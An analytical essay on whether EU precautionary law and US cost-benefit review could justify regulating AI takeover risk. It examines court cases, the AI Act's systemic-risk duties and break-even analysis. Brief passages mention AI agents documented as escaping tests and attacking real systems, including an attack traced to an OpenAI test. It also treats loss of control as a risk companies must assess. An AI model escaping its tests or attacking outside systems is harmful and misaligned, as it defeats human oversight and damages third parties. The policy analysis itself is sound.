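Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires environmental policy to be "based on the precautionary principle", wording that dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The article does not define precaution, but it requires the EU institutions to take account of the available scientific data and of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting.

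EU courts extended the principle beyond environmental policy. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease, and the Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998. It held that the institutions may protect human health before the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent. It noted that environmental policy aims, among other things, to protect human health, and that the treaty makes environmental protection part of every other policy. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, described precaution as a general principle of EU law covering public health, safety and the environment.

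Christiano's claim fits this scope only in part. Mass deaths are plainly a matter of public health, but a lasting loss of human self-determination is not, and it would count as "safety" only on a broad reading. EU judges developed the principle in cases about food, medicines and chemicals, so whether it covers such a loss is open to argument.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how to apply the principle. National ministers had asked for clear guidelines in 1999, after a series of food and health scares. The document is guidance and cannot change the treaty, but EU judges later adopted much of it.

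Officials start with a possible harm and commission a scientific evaluation, as complete as the data allow. Scientists identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects are, estimate who is exposed, and combine these into a judgment of how likely and how serious the harm is. They also state what they do not know. Nobody can make that combined judgment for AI takeover. The Commission foresaw such gaps and advised officials not to use the lack of a proven cause, or of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability", to justify doing nothing. Officials should also take account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible and reputable. Both instructions help someone in Christiano's position.

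Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable, which the Commission calls "an eminently political responsibility". They may do nothing, or they may choose measures ranging from funding research or warning the public to a legal ban.

Any measure has to meet several conditions, which also apply when the science is complete:

- It must be proportionate to the level of protection that politicians have chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. A ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
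- It must treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with measures in similar fields where scientists have all the data.
- Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. They should include an economic analysis where that is appropriate and feasible, but they may also consider public acceptability, and health outweighs economic considerations.
- They must review the measure as the science develops. It has no fixed expiry date and can stay as long as the data remain incomplete and the risk seems too high.

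Officials can also require the producer to supply the missing evidence. Companies already have to do the scientific work before they can sell medicines, pesticides or food additives.

The condition about costs was contentious from the start. A week before the Commission published its guidance, the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, urged it not to limit the principle for financial reasons, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). The Commission kept the condition but defined costs and benefits so broadly that a measure can meet it even after failing an economic test.

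Following all these steps does not determine how heavy a burden a given amount of uncertainty justifies, so two officials could both follow them correctly and one could fund research while the other imposed a ban. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites evidence that governments apply the principle with wide discretion, often in heavily politicised decisions.

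### What evidence the courts accept

The most important limit on precaution comes from two cases about animal feed. Farmers had long mixed small doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster. Since the 1970s many scientists had claimed that this bred antibiotic resistance that could spread to people, but nobody had proved the link. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of the antibiotics. Pfizer and Alpharma, which made two of them, sued, accusing the institutions of pursuing "zero risk".

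The Court of First Instance upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in 2002. According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a preventive measure requires a real risk, meaning some probability that the harm will occur. Scientifically unverified conjecture is not enough. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case law, quotes the judges as rejecting "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" but also as stating that the institutions do not need conclusive evidence.

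The judges wanted a scientific assessment of how likely the harm was, but "some probability" did not have to be a number, and they accepted an assessment full of gaps. The World Trade Organization's appeal body took a similar view of food safety rules in a dispute over growth hormones in beef, overruling a panel that had wanted a quantitative assessment and a minimum degree of risk. The European Commission noted the appeal body's view with approval.

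The feed judgments also gave politicians room to disagree with their advisers. The EU's scientific committee found insufficient evidence against Pfizer's product, virginiamycin, and did not advise a ban. The court upheld the ban because politicians are responsible for such decisions, though they must examine the committee's reasoning carefully and impartially. The Council had not consulted the committee about Alpharma's bacitracin zinc, but the court accepted that ban because the Council already had research on other antibiotics of the same class. The bacitracin ruling may be the nearest precedent for regulating AI models as a class because they share a feature, such as the computing power used to train them.

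Courts do not always uphold precautionary measures. In *Artegodan* the judges annulled the withdrawal of slimming drugs, partly because the authorities had no new scientific data and had only changed how they judged the drugs' effectiveness.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered who has to prove what in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary doses of neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, could seriously affect colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority to reassess the chemicals by the end of the year. In January 2013 the authority reported high acute risks to honeybees from several uses and many gaps in the data. By May the Commission had restricted the chemicals on around 100 crops.

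Bayer complained that the Commission had rushed and should have let it produce the missing data. The judges disagreed, ruling that when precaution applies, the Commission need not complete an exhaustive assessment or wait for studies that are under way. It must provide "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the chemical still meets the conditions for approval, but it does not have to resolve the uncertainty.

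In upholding a partial ban on Bayer pesticides, the EU's top court held that the Commission can open a review of an approval without new scientific knowledge, but needs new data to withdraw or amend the approval. A Bayer spokesperson quoted in *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (Insurance Journal, 2021) was therefore half right to say that the verdict gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, even if that evidence is not new.

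The burden of proof depends on the type of law. *Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini, 2020) examines *Blaise* (2019), in which activists on trial in France for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide rules were not precautionary enough. The Court of Justice upheld the rules, which require applicants to show that a pesticide is safe before selling it. After approval, the Commission has to raise reasonable doubt about the pesticide's safety. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to demonstrate the danger of products that don't need approval, although officials can shift the burden to the producer case by case.

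Judges defer to the political choice unless it contains a manifest error, but they check the scientific work behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) confirmed that the EU's classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen was void because the expert committee had not weighed all the relevant factors in a key study. A decision against an AI company could fail in the same way if, for example, an official used the Hugging Face attack as evidence against a released product without allowing for the fact that OpenAI had switched off its usual protections in the test that led to the attack.

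The early steps of Christiano's warning would probably pass the "mere conjecture" test, since several organisations have documented agents that broke out of tests and attacked real systems. A company would claim that officials were guessing about the final step, to a takeover. The officials would have a reasonable answer if they ordered only testing and reporting, because the feed and bee cases allow action on incomplete evidence. A forced slowdown would be harder to defend, since they would have to show that nothing milder could provide the protection they had chosen.

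### Protectionism, stagnation and the record so far

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precaution led the EU to adopt the AI Act, and that it can distort regulators' priorities, stifle innovation and justify protectionism. It adds that the Act's risk-management approach suits older AI systems better than large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications.

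Beef is the usual example of precaution used as protectionism. The EU banned hormone-treated meat in the 1980s, which mostly hurt North American exporters. In 1998 the WTO's appeal body found that the ban had no adequate risk assessment behind it, but overturned an earlier finding that it was a disguised trade barrier. When the European Commission (2000) launched its guidelines on precaution, it said that they guarded against disguised protectionism. Most of the companies that train the largest AI models are American or Chinese, so strict EU rules hurt foreign companies most. But the rules apply equally to the French company Mistral, and President Macron lobbied to soften them.

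The complaint about stagnation has had more influence in Brussels. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The complaint is difficult to test because Europe's weakness in AI also has to do with capital, energy prices and a fragmented market, and the AI Act is too recent to explain much of it.

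Defenders of the precautionary principle can cite the EU's restrictions on feed antibiotics in 1998 and neonicotinoids in 2013 as cases in which an early warning held up. The EU extended its ban to all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006, and by 2017 US regulators had stopped farmers from using medically important antibiotics for growth. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority confirmed the risks of neonicotinoids to bees, and the EU banned all outdoor use of the three main ones. A fair count would also include precautionary measures that turned out to be unnecessary. The OECD argues more generally that precaution is useful where the rewards of taking a risk are quick and go to a few, while the harms are distant, uncertain and spread over many people. Competition between AI developers fits that description fairly well.

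### What the Commission counted in 2021

Under its Better Regulation rules, the Commission must also write an impact assessment, which estimates costs and benefits, for any proposal with significant effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts, checks the draft. The Board gave the first assessment of the AI Act a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. It approved a revised version in March 2021, and the Commission published it with the proposal in April.

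That proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems that select job applicants. The Commission's analysts estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its price. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and businesses using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The analysts expected total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

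The analysts treated fewer harms to safety and fundamental rights as a real but unquantifiable benefit and did not estimate total benefits, so the Commission proposed the Act based on unquantified benefits. Unlike a US agency, it did not have to explain to an outside reviewer why such benefits justified the costs, though the Board is a partial equivalent.

The assessment covered harms from particular uses of AI, such as injuries from faulty products, biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. It did not estimate or model a catastrophe from a general-purpose AI model. That is understandable given the state of the debate at the time. ChatGPT was still 19 months away, and a law organised around uses had no obvious place for a model that people could use for almost anything.

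### How systemic risk entered the Act

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Council and the European Parliament were amending the proposal. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes policymakers as caught off guard by how quickly people adopted it. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for rules that would have required developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products run, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

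Over the autumn, negotiators moved towards light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising developers in Mistral and Aleph Alpha. After three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept the two levels of duties and gave a code of practice an official role. They called the heavier level "systemic risk", a term already used in banking and in the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

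Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

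A risk can be "reasonably foreseeable" without being proven, but it is not enough that someone can imagine it. The phrase doesn't settle whether an AI takeover qualifies, though the Act's introductory recitals give some guidance. They list dangers raised in international discussions, including help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems controlling a model that does not do what people intend. Legislators put these on a list of things that companies have to assess, without saying that any of them was likely.

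The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Chun and colleagues report that the figure was a compromise between camps in the Parliament and the Commission that wanted 10^24 and 10^26, so it does not mark a measured change in danger. The threshold is useful because a company can forecast and count operations before anyone knows what the model can do. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

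### What the companies have to do

Article 55 gives providers of these models, meaning the companies that put them on the market, four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

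These provisions are short, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 adds detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter contains ten commitments and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This is the closest EU rules come to Christiano's claim. For each risk, a company collects evidence, tests the model, considers scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It defines levels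 of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for what the tests might have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back the model or add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning.

Signatories also agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI connected its test with the Hugging Face attack, so it would have had until 25 July to report if the five-day limit covers an attack that began inside a company's own test. The limit may not apply, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. But the Commission took the view in its July 2025 guidelines that the systemic-risk duties apply throughout a model's life, starting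 with its main training run. No court has ruled on how the exemption fits with the Commission's view.

### Where the texts mention precaution

The Act does not mention the precautionary principle. Its legal basis is mainly Article 114 of the treaty, which concerns the single market, and not Article 191. Article 114 still leaves room for precaution, because it requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety and consumers. In 2000 the Commission cited that requirement as one of the foundations of its approach to precaution.

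The safety chapter of the Code invokes the principle in one of its opening recitals. Signatories recognise its importance for systemic risks that existing data are not yet enough to assess fully. They therefore agree to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. A recital guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own, but this one matters to the argument over AI takeover because it lets the AI Office expect a company to consider how its models are likely to develop as well as what they have already done.

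The table compares the steps of 2000 with the history of the systemic-risk rules.

| Step in the 2000 Communication | The systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Scientific evaluation before acting | Legislators had no formal evaluation of these models; companies now evaluate each one |
| Political decision on acceptable risk | Legislators set no level; each company proposes its own and the AI Office reviews it |
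| Proportionate measures | Heavier duties for a small number of models; no approval before sale |
| Comparison of costs and benefits | The 2021 assessment came before the duties, and nobody published an equivalent for them |
| Review as science develops | The Commission can change the computing threshold |
| Evidence from the producer | Companies test and report |

Some of the steps are there, but in a different order, because legislators acted first and made the companies produce the scientific evaluation afterwards. That is defensible where only the developer has access to the product, and it fits the advice to make rules that generate evidence. The second row is harder to reconcile with the Commission's guidance, which left politicians to decide what level of risk was acceptable for society. Under the Code, a company that profits from releasing a model drafts the definition of acceptable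 risk. The AI Office can object, but it has no official level of its own for comparison.

The AI Act is less precautionary about general-purpose models than EU law is about pesticides. A company cannot sell a pesticide in the EU until it has shown that the product meets the safety criteria, so doubt about its safety is enough to keep it off the market. The provider of an AI model with systemic risk can release it after writing a report and notifying the Commission, and the model stays on the market unless the Commission intervenes. AEI's description of the Act as a product of the precautionary principle is therefore overstated for general-purpose models, and also for most high-risk systems, whose providers check their own compliance and need no official approval.

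### The innovation principle and the Omnibus

Since 2013 a group of large companies, now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, has promoted an "innovation principle" as a counterpart to precaution. Kaivanto writes that it would require the EU institutions to fully assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a rule. Several scholars see it as a way for lobbyists to balance or even neutralise precaution. Kaivanto thinks that, on a modest reading of the wording, officials need only list all the costs of a rule, including the benefits people lose when it delays a useful product. Weak precaution already requires that. On an ambitious reading, officials would have to prevent any negative effect on innovation, and the principle would be as absolute as the strongest forms of precaution.

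The treaties do not mention an innovation principle, and EU law has no agreed definition of it. Yet the Commission said in a 2018 document that it would apply the principle to any new rules on AI. Kaivanto concludes that the innovation principle guided the development of the AI Act throughout. The 2018 statement shows what the Commission intended three years before it proposed the Act, but it is weaker evidence about the 2023 negotiations. The Act leaves out the precautionary principle, which makes the Commission's explicit commitment to the innovation principle striking.

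The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which entered into force on 27 July 2026, is the clearest recent success for those who want lighter rules. It postpones the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The Omnibus also adds some stricter rules, including a ban on AI tools that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

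The EU has delayed its rules on biased hiring software and unsafe machinery, whose harms are documented, sometimes with statistics. It has not delayed the duties for models with systemic risk, so the rules on loss of control and biological weapons remain in force. If it had ranked the rules by how well their benefits can be measured, it would have done the reverse. One reason may be that the systemic-risk rules affect a few very large companies, whereas the delayed high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses across the member states, and governments hear from those businesses.

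### What the Commission can now enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a model that seems dangerous. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

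The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order new safeguards only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The phrase resembles the "solid and convincing evidence" that was enough in the Bayer case, and a lawyer for the Commission would presumably argue for reading it in a precautionary way, so that gaps in the science do not count against the regulator.

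A company could cite *Fidenato* (2017) in reply. Italy had used emergency powers to stop farmers from growing a genetically modified maize, but EU law allowed such measures only where a serious risk was evident. The Court of Justice held that a government could not use the precautionary principle to loosen that condition. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, the Commission would have to substantiate its concern about a particular model before ordering safeguards for it, and a general warning from Christiano or anyone else would not be enough. The warning could still justify opening an evaluation, which is how the bee case began.

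## What does US regulatory review do with a benefit nobody can count?

An EU official with a credible warning about AI can open an evaluation while the science is still incomplete. To act on the same warning, a US federal agency needs a statute that lets it act, a written comparison of costs and benefits, and the White House's approval, and it usually has to defend its decision in court. The agency may rely on a benefit that nobody can count, but it has to justify doing so thoroughly.

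### From a statute to a courtroom

Agencies can make only the rules that Congress has authorised, and the courts have become stricter about this. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. Two years later it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. No federal statute gives an agency general power over the safety of AI models, so a rule to prevent AI takeover would probably fail for lack of legal authority before anyone had estimated its cost.

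The statute also determines how much evidence an agency needs. The leading case concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had good evidence of harm at much higher exposures, but little evidence of harm at ten parts per million. Its policy for substances that cause cancer was to assume that no level was safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

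The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four justices read the statute as requiring OSHA to show first that workers faced a significant risk, and a fifth voted with them for a different reason. The four said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but they said this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could lean towards caution in reading its data. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented with three others, objected that workers would bear the danger whenever scientists could not supply an estimate. OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, this time estimating that exposure over a working life would cause about 95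 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and about 10 at the new one.

Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent is far above one in a thousand. But OSHA based its figures on studies of workers who had fallen ill, while Christiano offers a judgment and says he has no model behind it. The ruling also interprets only a workplace safety statute, and Congress could write an AI law that required more or less evidence.

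In 1981, President Reagan told agencies to act only if benefits outweighed costs. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, instead requires a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs, and its definition of benefits includes those that are hard to quantify. An agency can therefore adopt a rule whose counted benefits fall short of its costs, provided it explains why the uncounted ones make up the difference. It should still choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires something else.

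The order covers "significant" rules, including those that raise new legal or policy issues. Rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year need a full analysis. President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in January 2025. In a full analysis, the agency explains why a federal rule is needed, forecasts what would happen without it (the baseline), sets out several alternatives and estimates the costs and benefits of each.

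OIRA normally reviews the draft twice, before the agency publishes the proposal for public comment and again before it issues the final rule. Each review can take up to 90 days, or longer if extended. OIRA belongs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which wrote Circular A-4. When the circular first appeared, OMB reminded agencies that its analysts would check their work against it and could send a rule back. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were long outside this review, but Trump brought them in with an order in February 2025.

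Nobody can sue an agency for breaking Executive Order 12866, but companies and campaign groups can ask a court to strike down a rule as arbitrary, and the agency's analysis then becomes part of the evidence. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled on fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The government had valued the avoided carbon emissions at zero because published estimates varied so widely. The court said the value was "certainly not zero" and told the agency to redo its work. By the same reasoning, an agency that knew of a serious AI danger and left it out of its analysis because experts disagreed could also lose.

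### What the 2003 circular asks of analysts

Before finishing the circular, the White House used OMB's *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2003) to invite public comment on the new guidelines and on how agencies should analyse and manage emerging risks. The draft guidelines warned analysts not to use unquantified effects as "trump cards", especially where the measured net benefits strongly favoured one option. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, complained in its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies had essentially ignored benefits without a price and that this wording would entrench the habit. It also defended precaution, arguing that with global warming, the only way to get the certainty the administration wanted was to wait and see what happened.

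The circular that OMB issued in September 2003 is more accommodating than the draft. It tells analysts that when they cannot put a price on every important effect, the option with the largest measured net benefit is not necessarily the best one. They should describe unquantified effects, explain why they could not count them, and list them in a table that highlights the most important. They can judge importance by how certain, large and reversible an effect is. AI takeover would rank at the top for size and irreversibility, and near the bottom for certainty. The circular has no formula for weighing these criteria against each other and leaves the ranking to professional judgment. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, OMB's primer for agency staff, has analysts evaluate unquantified effects in a separate step after the monetary calculations.

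OMB also wants analysts to describe how uncertain their figures are. For a rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more, they should present a formal analysis with probability distributions, which show how likely each possible outcome is. If there are no data, they can get estimates from a structured survey of experts. If even this is impossible, they can present separate scenarios without assigning probabilities. OMB warns that a worst-case analysis alone is usually inadequate because it does not give an expected value, so a regulator who followed maximin would have trouble getting her reasoning through OIRA.

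Analysts should also consider postponing a rule to do more research, and if they go ahead, they should explain why the cost of waiting exceeds the value of what they might learn. This resembles the earlier argument for waiting under deep uncertainty, but here the official who wants to act is the one who should explain. In the EU's Bayer case, by contrast, the judges let the Commission restrict the insecticides without waiting for studies that were already under way.

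Analysts must also calculate the totals at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption, and the higher one reflects the average pre-tax return on private investment. Analysts may add an estimate at a rate below 3% if a rule affects later generations. A $100 harm 30 years away is valued at about $41 today at 3% and about $13 at 7%. The choice of rate matters little for a harm as near as the one Christiano expects.

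The analysis must also focus on US residents and citizens and report effects abroad separately. An AI takeover would affect everyone, and US residents are about 4% of the world's population, so the main estimate would leave out about 96% of the deaths.

### The break-even calculation

If unquantified effects are likely to be important, the 2003 circular tells analysts to carry out a threshold or break-even analysis. They work out how small the unknown benefit could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. For a rule against a rare disaster, the unknown is usually a change in probability. Suppose that the disaster would cause a loss L, that its yearly probability is p₀ without the rule and p₁ with it, and that the rule costs C a year. The expected yearly benefit is (p₀ − p₁) × L. The rule pays for itself if

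(p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ C

and dividing both sides by L gives

p₀ − p₁ ≥ C / L

The analyst can calculate C/L without knowing p₀ or p₁. If a security rule costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would do $50 billion of damage, it breaks even when it cuts the yearly probability of the attack by 0.2 percentage points, or prevents one attack every 500 years on average. Whether it can do that depends on how likely the attack is without the rule. If the yearly probability is 2%, the rule must cut it by a tenth. If it is 0.5%, the rule must cut it by two-fifths, and if it is 0.1%, even a perfect rule would not be worth its cost.

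When a benefit depends on two unknown numbers, many combinations of them can make a rule break even. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the Biden administration's revision, gives the example of a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million. To break even, the rule must also prevent $10 million worth of sick days. Pollution causes 200,000 such days a year, so the rule breaks even if it prevents half of them and each is worth $100, or if it prevents a tenth and each is worth $500. Officials who disagree about both numbers can at least see which combinations would justify the rule.

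US agencies have used break-even analysis most in homeland security, where terrorists change their plans in response to defences and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. In 2008 US Customs and Border Protection required travellers from Canada and Mexico, including returning Americans, to show a passport or similar document at land borders. The agency could estimate the delays and the cost of the documents. It used a commercial model built for insurers to estimate expected yearly losses from terrorism, but it had no estimate of how much the rule would reduce them. It therefore calculated the percentage reduction needed for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, under different assumptions about the danger and the value of a life, and officials judged the rule worth having.

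The calculation can also count against a policy. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in US homeland-security spending since 2001, about $75 billion a year. They found that, to be worth the money, the extra spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. A reviewer can judge that implausible without a precise probability of terrorism.

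The main objection to break-even analysis is that it hides a guess. The arithmetic gives the reduction in risk that a rule must achieve, but an official still has to decide whether the rule will achieve it, which nobody knew at the start. The law professor Daniel Farber called the case for the method "uneasy" in the title of a 2014 article. The objection is strongest when the potential loss is enormous. Agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million to $12 million, according to OMB's 2023 text. At $11 million each, the lives of all 340 million people in the United States would be valued at about $3.7 quadrillion, more than 100 times the country's yearly output. An AI rule costing $1 billion a year would then break even if it cut the yearly probability of losing them all by less than one in three million.

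But that multiplication is not legitimate. The value of a life in these documents comes from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death, and OMB states that it does not apply to very large reductions in individual risk. People who would pay $1,100 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying could not pay $11 million each to avoid certain death. An agency would need some other figure for L, and its choice could make almost any rule pass or fail.

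Even so, the method has advantages over describing the benefit only in words, because it shows the public where the guess is and how far off it could be before the decision would change. Sunstein defends it especially for cases where an agency knows a lower or upper bound on the benefit. In the Times Square example, common sense supplies an upper bound. For AI takeover, expert estimates are so far apart that they provide hardly any bound. Christiano will think a required reduction of one in a million is trivially easy to achieve, while everyone else will find it impossible to check.

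### The 2023 revision and the return to 2003

OMB replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. The new text applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, so agencies had little time to use it.

| Subject | 2003 circular, in force again | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Default discount rate | 3% and 7%, both reported | 2% for the first 30 years |
| Whose benefits count | US citizens and residents; effects abroad reported separately | Usually US citizens and residents, but the main estimate may include people abroad, for example to encourage other countries to cooperate |
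| Break-even analysis | Analysts should do it when unquantified effects are likely to be important | Analysts may consider it |
| Formal uncertainty analysis | Expected for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more | Same threshold, when feasible and appropriate |

OMB's 2023 revision covered catastrophes in more detail. If analysts knew roughly what a disaster would cost but not how far a rule would lower its probability, they could show how large a reduction would justify the rule. When a rule might prevent a catastrophe, they could also count the long-run effects on others, including future generations. They were told not to leave out an effect merely because their estimate of it was highly uncertain, but to be particularly careful with highly speculative ones. The revision also encouraged them to allow for risk aversion, which leads people to pay more for fire insurance than their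 expected loss from fire. Doing so would lower the probability reduction needed to justify a rule against a catastrophe. But OMB noted that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid unprecedented risks.

Some economists thought the revision went too far. Kenkel, who commented on the draft, argued that its treatment of unpriced benefits and of discounting departed from standard practice, which tests whether a rule fixes a market failure and makes the economy more efficient. OMB changed parts of the draft before publishing the final version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB removed a passage on when agencies might choose cost-effectiveness analysis. The 2003 text is more favorable to that approach and calls for it alongside benefit-cost analysis in major health and safety rules. Cost-effectiveness analysis might be useful to an AI regulator with a fixed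 safety target.

Reinstating the 2003 circular hurt climate rules most, because their benefits depend on preventing damage decades away and outside the United States. For a catastrophe within a few years, a lower discount rate makes little difference, and C/L would be very small even counting only US losses. The 2003 circular still includes the instruction to do the break-even calculation. An agency regulating AI mainly lost explicit permission to apply that calculation to the probability of a catastrophe, which would have helped it in an argument with OIRA.

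The best date for the president's decision to return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4 is 31 January 2025, but sources give different dates because the return happened in steps. Bricker Graydon's *Executive Order Hub* gives 31 January as the date of Trump's Executive Order 14192, which told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the old one. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, also puts the rescission in January. Some lawyers cite 6 February, when the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An April date refers to Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes and which OMB restored to its earlier version on 8 April, according to its list of memoranda.

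### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14192 also contains the ten-for-one rule, which requires an agency proposing a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. For the 2025 fiscal year, the order also required the total cost of new regulations, minus the savings from repeals, to be well below zero. Neither requirement takes benefits into account. A rule that saved a thousand lives for $50 million would need the same ten repeals as one that saved nobody. An agency writing its first AI rules might not have ten old rules to repeal. But the order exempts regulations that concern national security, homeland security or foreign affairs, and officials could argue that the exemption covers a rule on AI and biological weapons, or on AI agents that break into computer systems.

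Some departments have put these requirements into their own procedures. A Transportation Department rule of April 2026 includes the ten-for-one requirement, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). The rule lets officials skip the cost-benefit analysis if they can explain why the expected impact or the need for safety makes one unnecessary. It also allows them to adopt a rule whose estimated costs exceed its benefits if they can explain why it is still warranted. The department aims to deregulate but has kept a way to adopt safety rules that fail a cost-benefit test, though it is hard to say how often officials will use it.

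Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science" tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where these are otherwise pertinent to the decision. One of the order's examples is a federal fisheries agency that used worst-case assumptions about harm to right whales when it restricted lobster fishing. An official could use this wording to dismiss the risk of AI takeover. But to call a scenario highly unlikely, the official would need a probability, and would have no better source for one than Christiano has. The exceptions are also broad, since a statute telling an agency to consider loss of control would satisfy the first.

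The European Commission advises against treating the lack of a probability as a reason to do nothing, and the order's language is nearly the opposite. The justices in the benzene case were somewhere in between, allowing regulators to make cautious assumptions when reading the data but still requiring them to show a significant risk.

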